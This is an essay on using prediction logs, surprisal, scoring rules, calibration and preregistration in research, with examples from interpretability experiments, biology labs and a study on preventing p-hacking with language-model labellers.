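Neither figure shows whether a surprise matters. Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, point out that nobody expects the exact number of specks of dust on a desk, yet the number isn't surprising. They argue that a fact is surprising only if it is both unexpected and significant to the person. On their account, "something else" may deserve the least attention even though it has the highest surprisal in the table, 4.32 bits. If the run stopped because the disk was full, for example, the researcher has learned only that she needs more disk space.

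### The surprise that hindsight removes

Suppose the probe scores 55%, and a month later the researcher remembers having given that band 0.40 instead of 0.10. Her note implies a surprisal of 3.32 bits, but her memory implies only 1.32. If the recorded probability was p and the remembered one is q, the loss is:

bits lost = (−log₂ p) − (−log₂ q) = log₂(q/p)

Here q is four times p, so she loses 2 bits of surprise. If she also shrinks her other four credences in proportion to make room for the 0.40, her remembered expected surprisal is 1.91 bits. The result was 1.44 bits more surprising than she should have expected, but she now remembers it as 0.59 bits less surprising than she expected, so she has little reason to think about it further.

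The loss depends on the ratio of the remembered probability to the original one, so a shift of ten percentage points can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Someone who gave an outcome 5% and remembers 15% loses 1.58 bits, while someone who gave it 50% and remembers 60% loses 0.26. Fischhoff's 1976 results look worse in bits than in percentage points because his volunteers inflated mainly their low probabilities. On the Aladdin question, the average original probability was 13% and the average remembered one was 25%. Someone with those two numbers would lose 0.94 bits, nearly a third of the original surprise.

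The formula gives a negative number when someone remembers a lower probability than she recorded, as she would if she exaggerated her surprise.

### Finer bands and rival hypotheses

Surprisal depends on how finely the researcher divides the outcomes. She could have split the band from 80 to 95% into three five-point bands and given each a third of her 0.50. A score of 88% would then have a surprisal of 2.58 bits instead of 1, even though her opinion of the probe was the same. Subtracting the expected surprisal only partly solves the problem. The finer division raises the expected surprisal from 1.88 to 2.67 bits, so the surprisal of a 55% score would exceed it by 0.65 bits instead of 1.44.

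Bunescu and Uduehi ran into the same problem when they measured how surprising a word is. A reader who sees "an infestation of" strongly expects some kind of pest, but many words name pests. Dividing the probability among those words makes the expectation look weak and raises the expected surprisal.

Bits are therefore comparable only between predictions that divide the outcomes in the same way. Boundaries also create artificial jumps in surprise. A score of 80.0% carries 1 bit and a score of 79.9% carries 2, even though the standard error on a test with 1,000 sentences is about 1.3 points, too large to distinguish the two scores. It seems best to put the boundaries where the researcher's next step would change, and not to move them after she sees the result.

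A bigger limitation is that she can't tell from surprisal which of her beliefs was wrong. To work that out, she needs at least two hypotheses and the probability of each result under each one. Suppose she has two, which she thinks are equally likely. The general hypothesis is that the model represents truth in the same way whatever the topic. The local hypothesis is that the probe has picked up cues found only in sentences about cities. The probabilities below are her own estimates, and the average of the two in each row is the credence in her note.

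| Accuracy | Probability if general | Probability if local | Likelihood ratio | Credence in general afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 9 to 1 for local | 0.10 |
| 60 to 80% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 to 1 for local | 0.20 |
| 80 to 95% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 7 to 3 for general | 0.70 |
| Over 95% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 13 to 7 for general | 0.65 |
| Something else | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |

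A likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Scores of 55% and 97% are equally surprising, at 3.32 bits each, but she should lower her credence in the general hypothesis from 50% to 10% after the first and raise it only to 65% after the second. A score of 70% is hardly more surprising than she should expect the result to be, yet it should lower her credence to 20%. "Something else" is the most surprising outcome and should not change her credence.

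The likelihood ratio also depends less on how she draws the bands. If she splits the 80 to 95% band into three, and both hypotheses divide their probability among the three in the same proportions, the ratio for each is still 7 to 3. It changes only if the hypotheses predict different distributions of scores within the band, and then the finer division provides real evidence.

Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, calls the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. A person adds this weight to her initial log-odds on a hypothesis to get her final log-odds. The odds are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six a third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and each other number multiplies them by 4/5. Good and Alan Turing added up such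 weights in their wartime codebreaking, using units that Turing named decibans. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4, which Good considered roughly the smallest change that human judgement can perceive. The researcher's score of 70% provides about six decibans of evidence for the local hypothesis.

However, the ratio compares only the hypotheses she has thought of. If someone had shuffled the labels in the chemistry file, the probe would score about 50%, and the local hypothesis would wrongly gain ninefold. *Significance testing with no alternative hypothesis* (Howard, 2009) proposes a measure of surprise for cases with no rival hypothesis. The measure is the sum of the amounts by which the probabilities of other outcomes exceed that of the actual outcome. With the credences in her note, it is 0 for a score of 88%, 0.25 for 70% and 0.55 for 55%. A high value is a reason to recheck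 her assumptions, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

### Writing down the updates in advance

If the researcher copies the last column of the table into her note before the run, she commits to changing her view in a particular way after each possible result. She also records how she thinks each result should change her view while she has no result to defend.

She can check the column with a little arithmetic. The average of her later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, has to equal her present credence:

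0.10 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.50

Suppose she had written that a score of 80% or more would raise her credence in the general hypothesis to 70%, and that anything else would leave it at 50%. The weighted average would be 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.62. She would then expect to become more confident than she is now, but if she can foresee the increase, she should make it today. Either her credence is already 62%, or a score below 80% has to lower it. This check reveals when someone plans to count successes in favour of a theory and explain failures away.

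She does not have to estimate every probability in the table separately. Good thinks it is often easier to judge the ratio of two probabilities than to judge each one. He also suggests splitting the evidence into pieces and checking the judgements against each other.

People who do not commit themselves tend to change their minds too little. Tetlock compared experts' forecasts with what happened and calculated how far the experts should have moved, given the odds they had stated. He distinguished "foxes", who draw on many ideas, from "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. According to *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter that describes his work, surprised foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs about 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way. If the researcher scored 70% and moved like a fox, she would lower her credence from 50% to about 32% instead of 20%. If she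 moved like a hedgehog, she would lower it only to about 44%. A written update lets her see that she has fallen short, though it does not force her to make the full change. Some experts have also stated in advance how findings about AI's effects would change their views.

A researcher may have good reasons to depart from the plan. For example, a bug or a third hypothesis she had not considered can make the old table irrelevant. She should then write the reason beside the original numbers and leave those numbers unchanged.

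She can also use the table to judge whether the experiment is worth running. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, introduced a measure that starts from the experimenter's prior beliefs. With two equally likely hypotheses, the researcher has 1 bit of uncertainty about which is true. Averaged over the possible results, the later credences in the table would leave her with 0.81 bits. She can therefore expect to gain 0.19 bits of information about her question, about a tenth of the 1.88 bits of surprisal she expects overall. The rest concerns the exact score, which she may not care about. If 0.19 bits seems too little for a month's work, she could look for a test on which the two hypotheses disagree more sharply.

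### Two scores that reward honest credences

A single surprisal is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because good forecasters also meet improbable results. To judge a series of predictions, the researcher needs to score each one and average the scores. An obvious rule, which Zhang and Ding consider in *Scoring Rules*, is to award as many points as the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, but this rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster believes the chance of snow is 60% and reports a probability x, she expects 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) points, or 0.4 + 0.2x. That is highest when she reports 100%, even though she believes the chance is 60%.

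Glenn Brier worried about the same problem at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complains that forecasters may study how to play the scoring system when they should be studying the weather. His solution was to square the errors. For each outcome, one takes the difference between the credence and the truth, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, then squares the differences and adds them up. Low scores are good, with 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right and 2 for one who was certain and wrong. If the probe scores 70%, the researcher's Brier score is:

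0.10² + (0.25 − 1)² + 0.50² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.835

A result in the band she thought most likely would have given a score of 0.335, and one under 60% would have given 1.135. For questions with only two answers, many people count just one of the two squared errors, so their scores run from 0 to 1.

With this simpler version, it takes one line to show that honesty pays. Someone who believes that an event has probability p but reports x expects a penalty of:

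p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on her report, and the first has its minimum, zero, when x = p. Exaggerating in either direction therefore makes her expected score worse.

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. In base 2 it is the surprisal, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports x, her expected penalty is −p log x − (1 − p) log(1 − x). Its slope is proportional to −p/x + (1 − p)/(1 − x), which is negative when x is below p and positive when x is above p, so the penalty is lowest at x = p. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a score strictly proper if the forecaster's expected penalty is lower when she reports exactly what she believes than when she reports anything else.

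The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. If the researcher believes something at 80% but reports 99%, her expected Brier penalty rises from 0.16 to 0.20, while her expected logarithmic penalty rises from 0.72 to 1.34 bits. If she gives a credence of zero to something that then happens, her logarithmic penalty is infinite, and her average stays infinite however well she predicts afterwards. This is another reason to leave a few per cent for "something else". *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the logarithmic score depends only on the credence she gave to the outcome that happened. The Brier score also depends on how she spread the rest among the other outcomes.

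For a private record, either will do. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so anyone comparing forecasters should choose the score before seeing the results. The comparison is fair only if the forecasters predicted the same things. Otherwise, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, one mistakes easier prediction tasks for skill. For example, a researcher who predicts only that her code will run can score very well.

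A simple baseline helps with this. Brier gives an example of ten rain forecasts with an average score of 0.19. It rained three times out of ten, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.42, so the real forecaster could tell wet occasions from dry ones. The researcher could compare her own average with the one she would have got by giving every probe experiment the same credences, based on how earlier ones turned out.

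Both proofs assume that the forecaster cares only about her score. If she also wants to impress a supervisor with her confidence, or can influence the result, a proper score no longer guarantees an honest report.

### What twenty predictions reveal about calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Someone is well calibrated at 80% if about four in five of the events she gives that probability happen. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that it rained only half the time when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more. He suggested that they adjust their scale.

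A researcher who wants to do the same will need more predictions than she probably has. Suppose she has made twenty at 80%, and the results are independent of one another. If she is perfectly calibrated, she should expect sixteen to come true, but there is a 96% chance that the number will be anywhere from thirteen to nineteen. A hit rate as low as 65% or as high as 95% is therefore compatible with perfect calibration.

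Many badly calibrated forecasters would also score in the same range. If her predictions at 80% come true only 60% of the time, she still has a 42% chance of getting at least thirteen out of twenty right. Even sixteen successes, which is exactly 80%, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94% (the 95% confidence interval). She would need about 140 predictions at 80% to have a good chance of noticing that her true rate is 70%.

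Statisticians show this uncertainty on a graph of stated probabilities against observed frequencies, where perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) describes how to draw a band around the diagonal that shows how far the points would fall from it by chance if the forecasts were calibrated. Only points outside the band are evidence of miscalibration. For twenty predictions at 80%, the band would run from roughly 65% to 95%.

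Pooling predictions made at different confidence levels gives the researcher more data, but it can hide errors that cancel out, such as overconfidence at 90% and underconfidence at 60%. Her predictions may also depend on one another. If all twenty are about probes on the same model and rest on the same belief about how it represents truth, they may be wrong together. They would then give her little more evidence about her calibration than a few predictions about unrelated experiments.

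## Keeping a prediction log during research

A researcher who makes one prediction every working day, all at 80%, needs more than six months to collect the about 140 predictions that could reveal a modest error in her calibration. She will give up the log if it isn't useful sooner. During those months, its main use is to catch single surprises by reminding her what she expected from each day's experiment while she deals with the result.

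### Before the run, at the result and at the review

No experiments seem to have compared ways of keeping a log. But research on hindsight bias has found that people tend to find a result more obvious once they have an explanation for it. This suggests that the researcher should write her prediction before she can see any output, record the result before she explains it, and keep the explanation separate from both.

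A full entry like the one she wrote for her probe, with five bands and a rule for bugs, might take ten minutes, which is reasonable for an experiment that will take her a week. For an ordinary run, one line is enough if it gives the measurement, a threshold, a credence and a reason.

When the run ends, she copies the number into the log, applies her resolution rule, and writes a few words about her reaction to the result. She then tries to explain it, and next to each explanation she writes a check that could prove it wrong. If an AI agent ran the experiment for her, she should look at the raw number before reading the agent's summary, because the summary will probably already contain an explanation. As with her planned updates, she leaves the original prediction unchanged, even if it contains a silly mistake.

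Three invented entries from the week of the probe experiment might look like this:

| Date | Prediction and credence | Result | First reaction | Explanation and next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The probe scores at least 80% on chemistry (60%) | 76% | A bit low | Perhaps an unlucky random seed. Train it again with another. |
| 5 March | The second seed scores within 3 points of the first (85%) | 75% | As expected | Not the seed. Look at which sentences it gets wrong. |
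| 6 March | Leaving out sentences with "not" costs under 5 points (70%) | Down 14 points | Very surprised | The probe may rely on "not". Test it on balanced sentences. |

Without the last prediction, she could easily have seen the 14-point drop and thought it obvious that a probe would detect negation. The dull-looking entry for 5 March rules out an excuse for the previous day's result.

Once a week she rereads the log. She looks for surprises whose explanations she hasn't finished checking, because in another month she will probably treat those explanations as established. She also looks for surprises in the same direction. If her predictions were equally likely to be too high or too low, six independent misses would all fall on the same side only about 3% of the time. Six scores in a row below her predictions therefore suggest that she is too optimistic about something, possibly the same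 thing each time.

A monthly review can show a researcher patterns that emerge slowly. She might count how often she blamed a bug for an unwelcome result and how often she then found one. She can also count the predictions she made at 95% confidence or more. If nearly all her predictions were that confident and came true, she has been choosing easy questions or running experiments she didn't need.

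In April 2025, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, published advice recommending that researchers do a weekly review. He suggested they ask themselves questions such as what mistakes they have made and what they are confused about. Researchers who keep a prediction log can answer from dated entries instead of from memory.

### Notebooks, PredictionBook and Fatebook

A plain lab notebook is enough for this. The researcher dates each page and writes in ink, so any later change to an entry is visible, and nobody else needs to see the notebook. If she prefers a text file, version control software offers similar protection by storing each saved version with its date. With either method, she has to keep track of when predictions come due and work out her own scores.

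The researcher does have to make a point of writing down her expectations, since scientists often don't. In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar (1997) describes a year he spent in four biology laboratories. He found that their weekly meetings gave a much more accurate picture of how ideas developed than lab books, interviews or papers did. The scientists often could not remember the steps that had led them to a concept. Dunbar got round this by interviewing them about their hypotheses before and after each meeting, so in effect he kept a log for them.

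A more detailed notebook can preserve much more. Dunbar and Klahr (2012), in *Scientific Thinking and Reasoning*, describe how Kulkarni and Simon used the diaries of the biochemist Hans Krebs to work out how he discovered the urea cycle, by which the body gets rid of excess nitrogen. One habit they identified was his pursuit of unusual findings.

PredictionBook is a website for tracking predictions. According to *Calibrating our Confidence*, the user enters a prediction, her confidence in it and the date when the answer will be known. When that date comes, she records whether she was right, and the site updates her statistics. She can keep a prediction private or make it public, which lets other people add their own confidence levels. Bellroy's *PredictionBook* page on the code-sharing site GitHub shows that the company archived the code on 10 January 2024, so the site is an odd choice for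 someone starting a log now.

Fatebook is a newer tool from a charity called Sage. Sage says on its *About* page that people can use it on the web, through a browser extension or in the team chat program Slack, and that they resolve each prediction as yes, no or ambiguous. The announcement *Fatebook the fastest way to make and track predictions* adds that the site emails users when it is time to resolve a question. Predictions are private by default, but users can share them with particular people or everyone. As users resolve their questions, they build up Brier scores and a calibration chart.

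If the only options were yes and no, the researcher would have to turn her five bands into separate questions, such as whether the probe will score at least 80%. The option "ambiguous" is suitable when a run crashes. If she also uses it for unwelcome results that she feels don't quite count, her predictions will look more accurate than they were.

When a researcher asks a question in a Slack channel, anyone in the channel can make a forecast, and only her team can see the answers. Sage says on *Fatebook for Slack* that the app receives only the messages in which someone uses its command or mentions it by name. She can hide a prediction from colleagues by sending it to the app in a direct message.

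Forecasting in a team channel, unlike keeping a private log, shows the researcher whether other people could foresee a result. If the probe fails to reach 80%, for example, the researcher may find that four colleagues had given it less than a 30% chance. But colleagues may also copy the first number they see. For this reason, a PredictionBook user once asked for a way to hide other people's estimates until she or he had entered one. A team could have everyone write down a number privately before anybody posts. Sage promises that forecasting will help teams make better decisions, but it supports this only with testimonials from satisfied users, none of them about a scientific experiment.

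### How often biologists' expectations failed

Logging predictions is useful partly because scientists often get results they didn't expect. The best counts of how often this happens come from Dunbar's recordings of laboratory meetings in the early 1990s. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analysed 12 meetings at three of the laboratories, where molecular biologists studied bacteria, parasites and viruses. The scientists reported 417 results from 165 experiments, and 223 of the results (53%) went against their predictions.

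The scientists initially blamed the method for 196 of the 223 unexpected results, supposing for instance that they had used the wrong incubation temperature, and offered a theoretical explanation for only 27. They followed up 154 of the results with further experiments, and 84 turned up again. They then explained 51 of those 84 by changing their theories and still blamed the method for the other 33. Dunbar made a similar point to Times Higher Education, rejecting the notion that a single revolutionary result makes scientists change their minds.

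The scientists had some reason to suspect the method, since they said in interviews that experiments often go wrong for technical reasons. Of the 154 results they followed up, 84 recurred and 70 did not, so "something went wrong with the run" was a much less reliable explanation than its popularity suggests. A researcher who keeps count of the bugs she suspects and the ones she finds can learn how far to trust that explanation in her own work. She would also notice results she hadn't followed up, like the 69 that the biologists left alone. Some of those were probably not worth the trouble, but she should drop such a result deliberately, not because she has forgotten that it surprised her.

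Experiments conflict on whether the mere possibility of error gives people an excuse to dismiss data against their hypothesis. In a 1989 study by Gorman, as described by Dunbar and Klahr, participants who knew that their data might contain errors blamed error for any data against their favoured hypothesis. Other researchers did not confirm this. In a simulation by Fugelsang and colleagues, 32 students saw cases one at a time and judged whether a red pill caused happiness. Strong evidence affected their ratings less when they had read a theory implying that the pill should do nothing. This difference was statistically significant after 10, 20 and 30 cases but not after 40, which fits the biologists' habit of waiting for a surprise to recur.

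The 53% figure may not hold for laboratory work as a whole. Scientists may bring puzzling results to meetings and leave out routine ones, which would make the figure too high. They may also forget what they had expected and present a surprising result as an expected one, which would make it too low.

In the fourth laboratory, Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker counted the experiments without predictions separately. Of the 70 experimental conditions discussed at four meetings, 22 gave expected results, 18 gave unexpected results, and 30 were from exploratory experiments, which the scientists had run just to see what would happen. When the scientists had made a prediction, the result contradicted it 45% of the time.

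These scientists paid attention to their surprises. At the meetings, their colleagues discussed the 18 unexpected results in 176 exchanges, almost ten per result, and the 22 expected ones in 23, about one per result. Ten of the unexpected results were inconsistent with the scientists' hypotheses, and eight of those ten led someone to propose a new hypothesis. A laboratory that already discusses its surprises every week may gain less from a log than a researcher who works alone.

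Dunbar did find that scientists ignored one kind of surprise. It came early in a project and contradicted only an auxiliary assumption, one they had made to get the experiment to work. Such a surprise seems minor when it happens, and the scientist may have forgotten it by the time it matters. A dated log entry could help even a careful group remember it, though nobody has tested whether it does.

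### Which AI experiments can their authors predict?

Dunbar's figures come from biology, where a contaminated dish can spoil an experiment for reasons unrelated to any theory. There is less evidence about AI research, and the most specific is one person's recollection. In 2021, Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, joined an online dispute over which kinds of alignment research are valuable. Another participant had suggested that, at least at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, more than 80% of the work of writing a paper goes into getting results that the author could predict once they had the idea.

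Shah answered that this did not match his experience at all. He looked through his past AI papers and found only two where, at the start of the project, he could have predicted the results of the first algorithm he tried. He had intended one from the start to communicate an idea. The other reported baselines, results meant only for comparison with the real research, and he wasn't sure he would have predicted those. In several other projects, the idea had seemed just as convincing, but the first attempt had failed.

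Shah's opponent withdrew the 80% estimate. Shah didn't say how many papers he had looked through, so we can't calculate a rate from his two papers. He was also relying on memory rather than a log, in the middle of an argument. But hindsight bias would have made him remember more results as predictable, so it doesn't explain why he remembered so few.

Shah also described a talk he had given about an algorithm that infers what people want from the state they have left their surroundings in. He told the audience that some of the results puzzled him because he had expected something different. Many in the audience thought for a while and then explained why the results were to be expected. Shah remained unconvinced. He and his collaborators found that a mathematical result they had borrowed was extremely unreliable in their setting, where they had only one starting state to work from. When they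 derived a better version, the algorithm behaved as he had first expected.

The audience had come up with a sensible explanation for what was in effect an error. Shah might have accepted it if he had been less certain of his earlier expectation. But he searched for a fault because he disliked the result, and he might not have found the same fault if he had liked it. A log won't cure this bias, but it can show a researcher whether she looks for bugs only after disappointing results.

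Shah's cynical guess was that other people think AI experiments are predictable because most of them see only finished papers. A reader knows that the algorithm probably worked, or there would be no paper, and the introduction prepares her for the results. If an algorithm meant to raise scores on Atari games turns out only to learn the games from less data, the introduction will be about learning from less data. If Shah is right, how easily someone predicts published results is a poor guide to how well she would predict her own.

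After conceding, Shah's opponent suggested that there are two ways to do science. In some fields, plausible ideas are easy to come up with and only experiments can show which are right, while in others the hard part is finding the right theory, and experiments serve mainly to convince other people. The participants had to guess which description fitted alignment research. If they had logged what they expected from their first runs, they could have counted how often they were right.

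### What a log costs, and when to skip it

Many interpretability experiments take only minutes. A researcher who runs thirty in a day and spends a minute predicting each will lose half an hour, and more if the interruptions break her concentration. Nanda, who urges researchers to move fast, thinks putting explicit numbers on everything is generally overkill. When testing hypotheses, he still asks which one made an observation more likely, not just whether his favourite predicted it. That takes seconds, but he asks it after seeing the observation, so hindsight can affect his answer.

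A researcher can save most of the time she spends writing predictions by making one for each batch of experiments instead of one for each run. She writes one line about the results she expects from the whole batch before a morning of thirty short experiments, or before an AI agent tries fifty settings overnight. She will miss some small surprises this way, but she would probably have abandoned the log if she had to write thirty entries a day.

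People abandon logs for other reasons as well. In *Track your calibration*, an early notice of PredictionBook, Yudkowsky (2009) foresaw that people would find it hard to think of good short-term predictions and to keep going when the results were discouraging, as he thought they probably would be. Experiments largely solve the first problem by supplying a new question every few days. Discouraging results may tempt a researcher to log only what she is sure of. She can guard against this by deciding in advance which runs need an entry, such as every run longer than an hour, or by letting a colleague choose the question. Yudkowsky expected people to use the site mainly because they challenged one another to put predictions on record.

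Writing down a view may also make it harder to give up. A researcher who writes out why her probe should work may become as attached to the idea as people did to their explanations of the fake data about firefighters. She has less to defend if she records a credence of 60% instead of a flat statement that the probe will work, and if she keeps the note private. Writing down one reason she might be wrong should also help. In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview by The Inside View, Nanda advises researchers to have at least two hypotheses in mind and to assume that both are probably wrong. It is unknown whether these measures outweigh the added attachment from writing a view down.

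In exploratory work, a log can do harm if the researcher takes it too seriously. Nanda warns that the usual picture of hypothesis testing misleads people at this stage, because it depends on being able to list all the hypotheses. He thinks most of one's probability should normally go to "something I haven't thought of yet". A researcher who spends a morning splitting her probability between two explanations may look only for evidence that separates them, and so miss a third. In the interview, he says he has worked most productively by plotting things and following his curiosity in a fairly undirected way.

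He also says there that if you have no idea what is going on, "it's hard to notice what's surprising". So even a researcher doing exploratory work benefits from a few rough guesses. Before opening a plot, she might write that she expects two clusters and has no idea what will separate them. When she expects nothing in particular, she can write "exploratory, no prediction", as Dunbar might have coded 30 of his 70 conditions. The label takes a few seconds, and a year later it will stop her from presenting a pattern she found by chance as one she had predicted.

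An entry is most worth writing when the run is slow or expensive, when the researcher will act differently depending on the result, or when she could explain success and failure equally well. It is also worth writing when a team disagrees, because the people who turn out to be wrong will be most tempted to remember having agreed with the others. She can skip the entry when she is fixing a typing error or checking that a file loads, because she will know the answer in seconds and nobody will later care whether she predicted it.

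## Preregistration and what it leaves out

A private log can remind a researcher what she expected, but it gives her readers little reason to trust her published analysis. She may have tried nine analyses before it and reported the tenth because it worked. Preregistration addresses this by putting a dated plan where she cannot quietly change it.

### Choosing the test or the hypothesis afterwards

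Many fields call a result statistically significant if data at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. The 5% applies to a single test the researcher chose without looking at the data. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, describe a biomedical researcher who predicts only that a treatment will improve health. After measuring five outcomes, she decides the one that improved is the most relevant. If the treatment does nothing and the outcomes are independent, at least one of the five tests will be significant about 23% of the time.

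Correcting for the number of tests a researcher ran does not fully solve this. If she plots her data, notices a promising pattern and tests only that pattern, she has run one test, but she would have run a different one if the data had looked different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this problem the garden of forking paths. Nobody can list all the tests she might have chosen or say how often her procedure would therefore produce a false alarm.

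Inventing the hypothesis after seeing the results, or HARKing, causes a similar problem. The researcher uses the same data to form an idea and to test it, so the test can't show that the idea is wrong. Nosek and colleagues point out that she may do this honestly, because hindsight bias can make her believe she predicted the result.

### From the plan to the reported deviations

*Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest method, in which a researcher fills in a form on a registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted. She states her hypotheses, measures, sample size, rules for excluding data and statistical tests. AsPredicted has 11 prompts, and the standard OSF form has 14 compulsory questions. The registry date-stamps the plan and keeps a copy that she cannot delete, but nobody checks the plan's quality.

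After registering her plan, a researcher runs the study, carries out the planned analysis, links her paper to the plan and reports any deviations. Nosek and colleagues give the example of Jolene, who plans to test 100 infants. Only 60 parents bring their babies, and some of the babies fall asleep, which her plan doesn't mention. If she decides what to do about sleeping babies before she sees the outcomes, her analysis is still a valid test of her prediction. If she decides afterwards, she can still report the change and her reason for it, and readers can judge how much it matters. *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, by Nosek, Beck and colleagues, advises researchers in her position to report the results of both analyses, original and changed, where they can.

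In a registered report, reviewers read the introduction and methods before the author collects data, and they can ask for changes. If the editors approve the study, they promise to publish it whatever the results, so the author gains much less from a positive result. According to *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019), the parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced a prototype in the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s. The journal *Cortex* later established the modern format.

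Registered reports suit some research badly. Binney and colleagues found that only one of the 62 registered reports *Cortex* accepted from 2018 to 2022 included people with a neuropsychological condition, compared with nearly half of the journal's ordinary research articles from 2022. Such patients are hard to recruit, and a researcher who has to study whoever is available can't easily promise reviewers exactly what she will do.

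### Fixing a test and recording an expectation

A registered plan fixes how a researcher will test her hypothesis, but it doesn't have to include how likely she thinks each result is. A recent study of language models shows the difference.

Scientists now use language models to label their data, and a scientist who dislikes the labels can reword the prompt or change a setting until she gets the ones she wants. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that she register her procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, because she can't tune her prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet.

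To test this, Thomas and colleagues tried to get models to produce false conclusions in two tasks. In one, models judged whether people or AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before the public had language models. In the other, models read food diaries and judged which of two days was lower in calories, though neither day was lower on average. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. After trying 14 existing models, they registered their plan on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model to appear was Grok 4.20. Seven combinations had worked on the model before it, and six of those failed on Grok 4.20.

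The plan constrained them in useful ways. Six eligible models came out after they registered, but they had already committed to treating the first as the real test. They had also fixed the threshold at 53%. A conventional significance test on the diaries would have required 59%, so without the plan they could have chosen between two defensible definitions of a hack after seeing which looked better.

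But the commitments they list do not include a probability that the hacks would fail. Suppose one of the three thought each hack had a 70% chance of failing on the new model, independently of the others. She would have given six or more failures out of seven a 33% chance, so the result would have carried 1.6 bits of surprise. If another thought each hack had a 40% chance of failing, she would have given the same result a chance of about 2%, or 5.7 bits of surprise. The second would have had much more to rethink, but their shared plan would not show this difference in their expectations.

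Suppose some researchers registered nothing and only wrote in a notebook, "We are 80% sure that most of the hacks will fail on the next model." This entry records how surprised they should be if most of the hacks succeed. It leaves them free to decide later what counts as a hack, which model is "next" and which faulty outputs to drop. They could settle those choices in advance with a stricter resolution rule, but the entry would then be nearly a plan, and readers would still have to trust that they hadn't thrown away other entries.

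A researcher can add her credences to the registration form in a few minutes, but few seem to do so. *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022) reports that researchers who register predictions generally state only a direction, such as that a treatment will help, and sometimes a relative size. If the treatment fails to help, the surprise is 1.2 bits for someone who was 55% sure it would and 4.3 bits for someone who was 95% sure. Nosek and colleagues also accept plans for exploratory analyses with no hypothesis, so some plans don't even state a direction.

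This may help explain why Blank and colleagues found no relation between preregistering a study and later considering its results expected. A presenter who had registered only a direction could look up whether she was right, but not how confident she had been. Even a registered direction can be a useful reminder. The psychologist E.J. Wagenmakers, quoted in a PLOS blog post about a workshop on preregistration, said of spelling out his expectations, "It attends me to the fact that I was wrong."

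### How often registered studies succeed

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is hard to believe as a record of what psychologists found. Even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would have needed about a 96% chance of detecting the effects, and psychology studies often have a lower chance than that. Failed studies must have gone unpublished, or researchers must have adjusted their analyses or hypotheses until the results supported the hypotheses. Scheel and colleagues think registered reports plausibly reduce these problems. The comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the format, because researchers choose when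 to use it. They may choose it for the hypotheses they doubt most, since a registered report guarantees them a publication even if the hypothesis fails.

Registered reports seem to be at least as careful and original as ordinary papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports higher for rigour and overall quality, and similarly for novelty and creativity.

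The evidence for preregistration without peer review is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two earlier comparisons in which preregistered studies had fewer positive results, 64% against 79% in one and 48% against 66% in the other. Both comparisons included registered reports as well as ordinary preregistered studies. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 that were not preregistered and found no clear difference in how often results were significant or how large the effects were. Their estimate for significance is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. The preregistered studies had larger samples, averaging 960 participants against 537.

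One likely reason for the weaker effect is that researchers depart from their plans without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* checked 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* against their plans. All but two deviated, and only one disclosed every deviation. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, four papers, or 28% of the sample, either kept to the plan or disclosed every change. Many of the undisclosed changes may have been sensible, but readers who see that a study was preregistered will probably assume it followed the plan. Binney and colleagues say few if any journals require reviewers to check.

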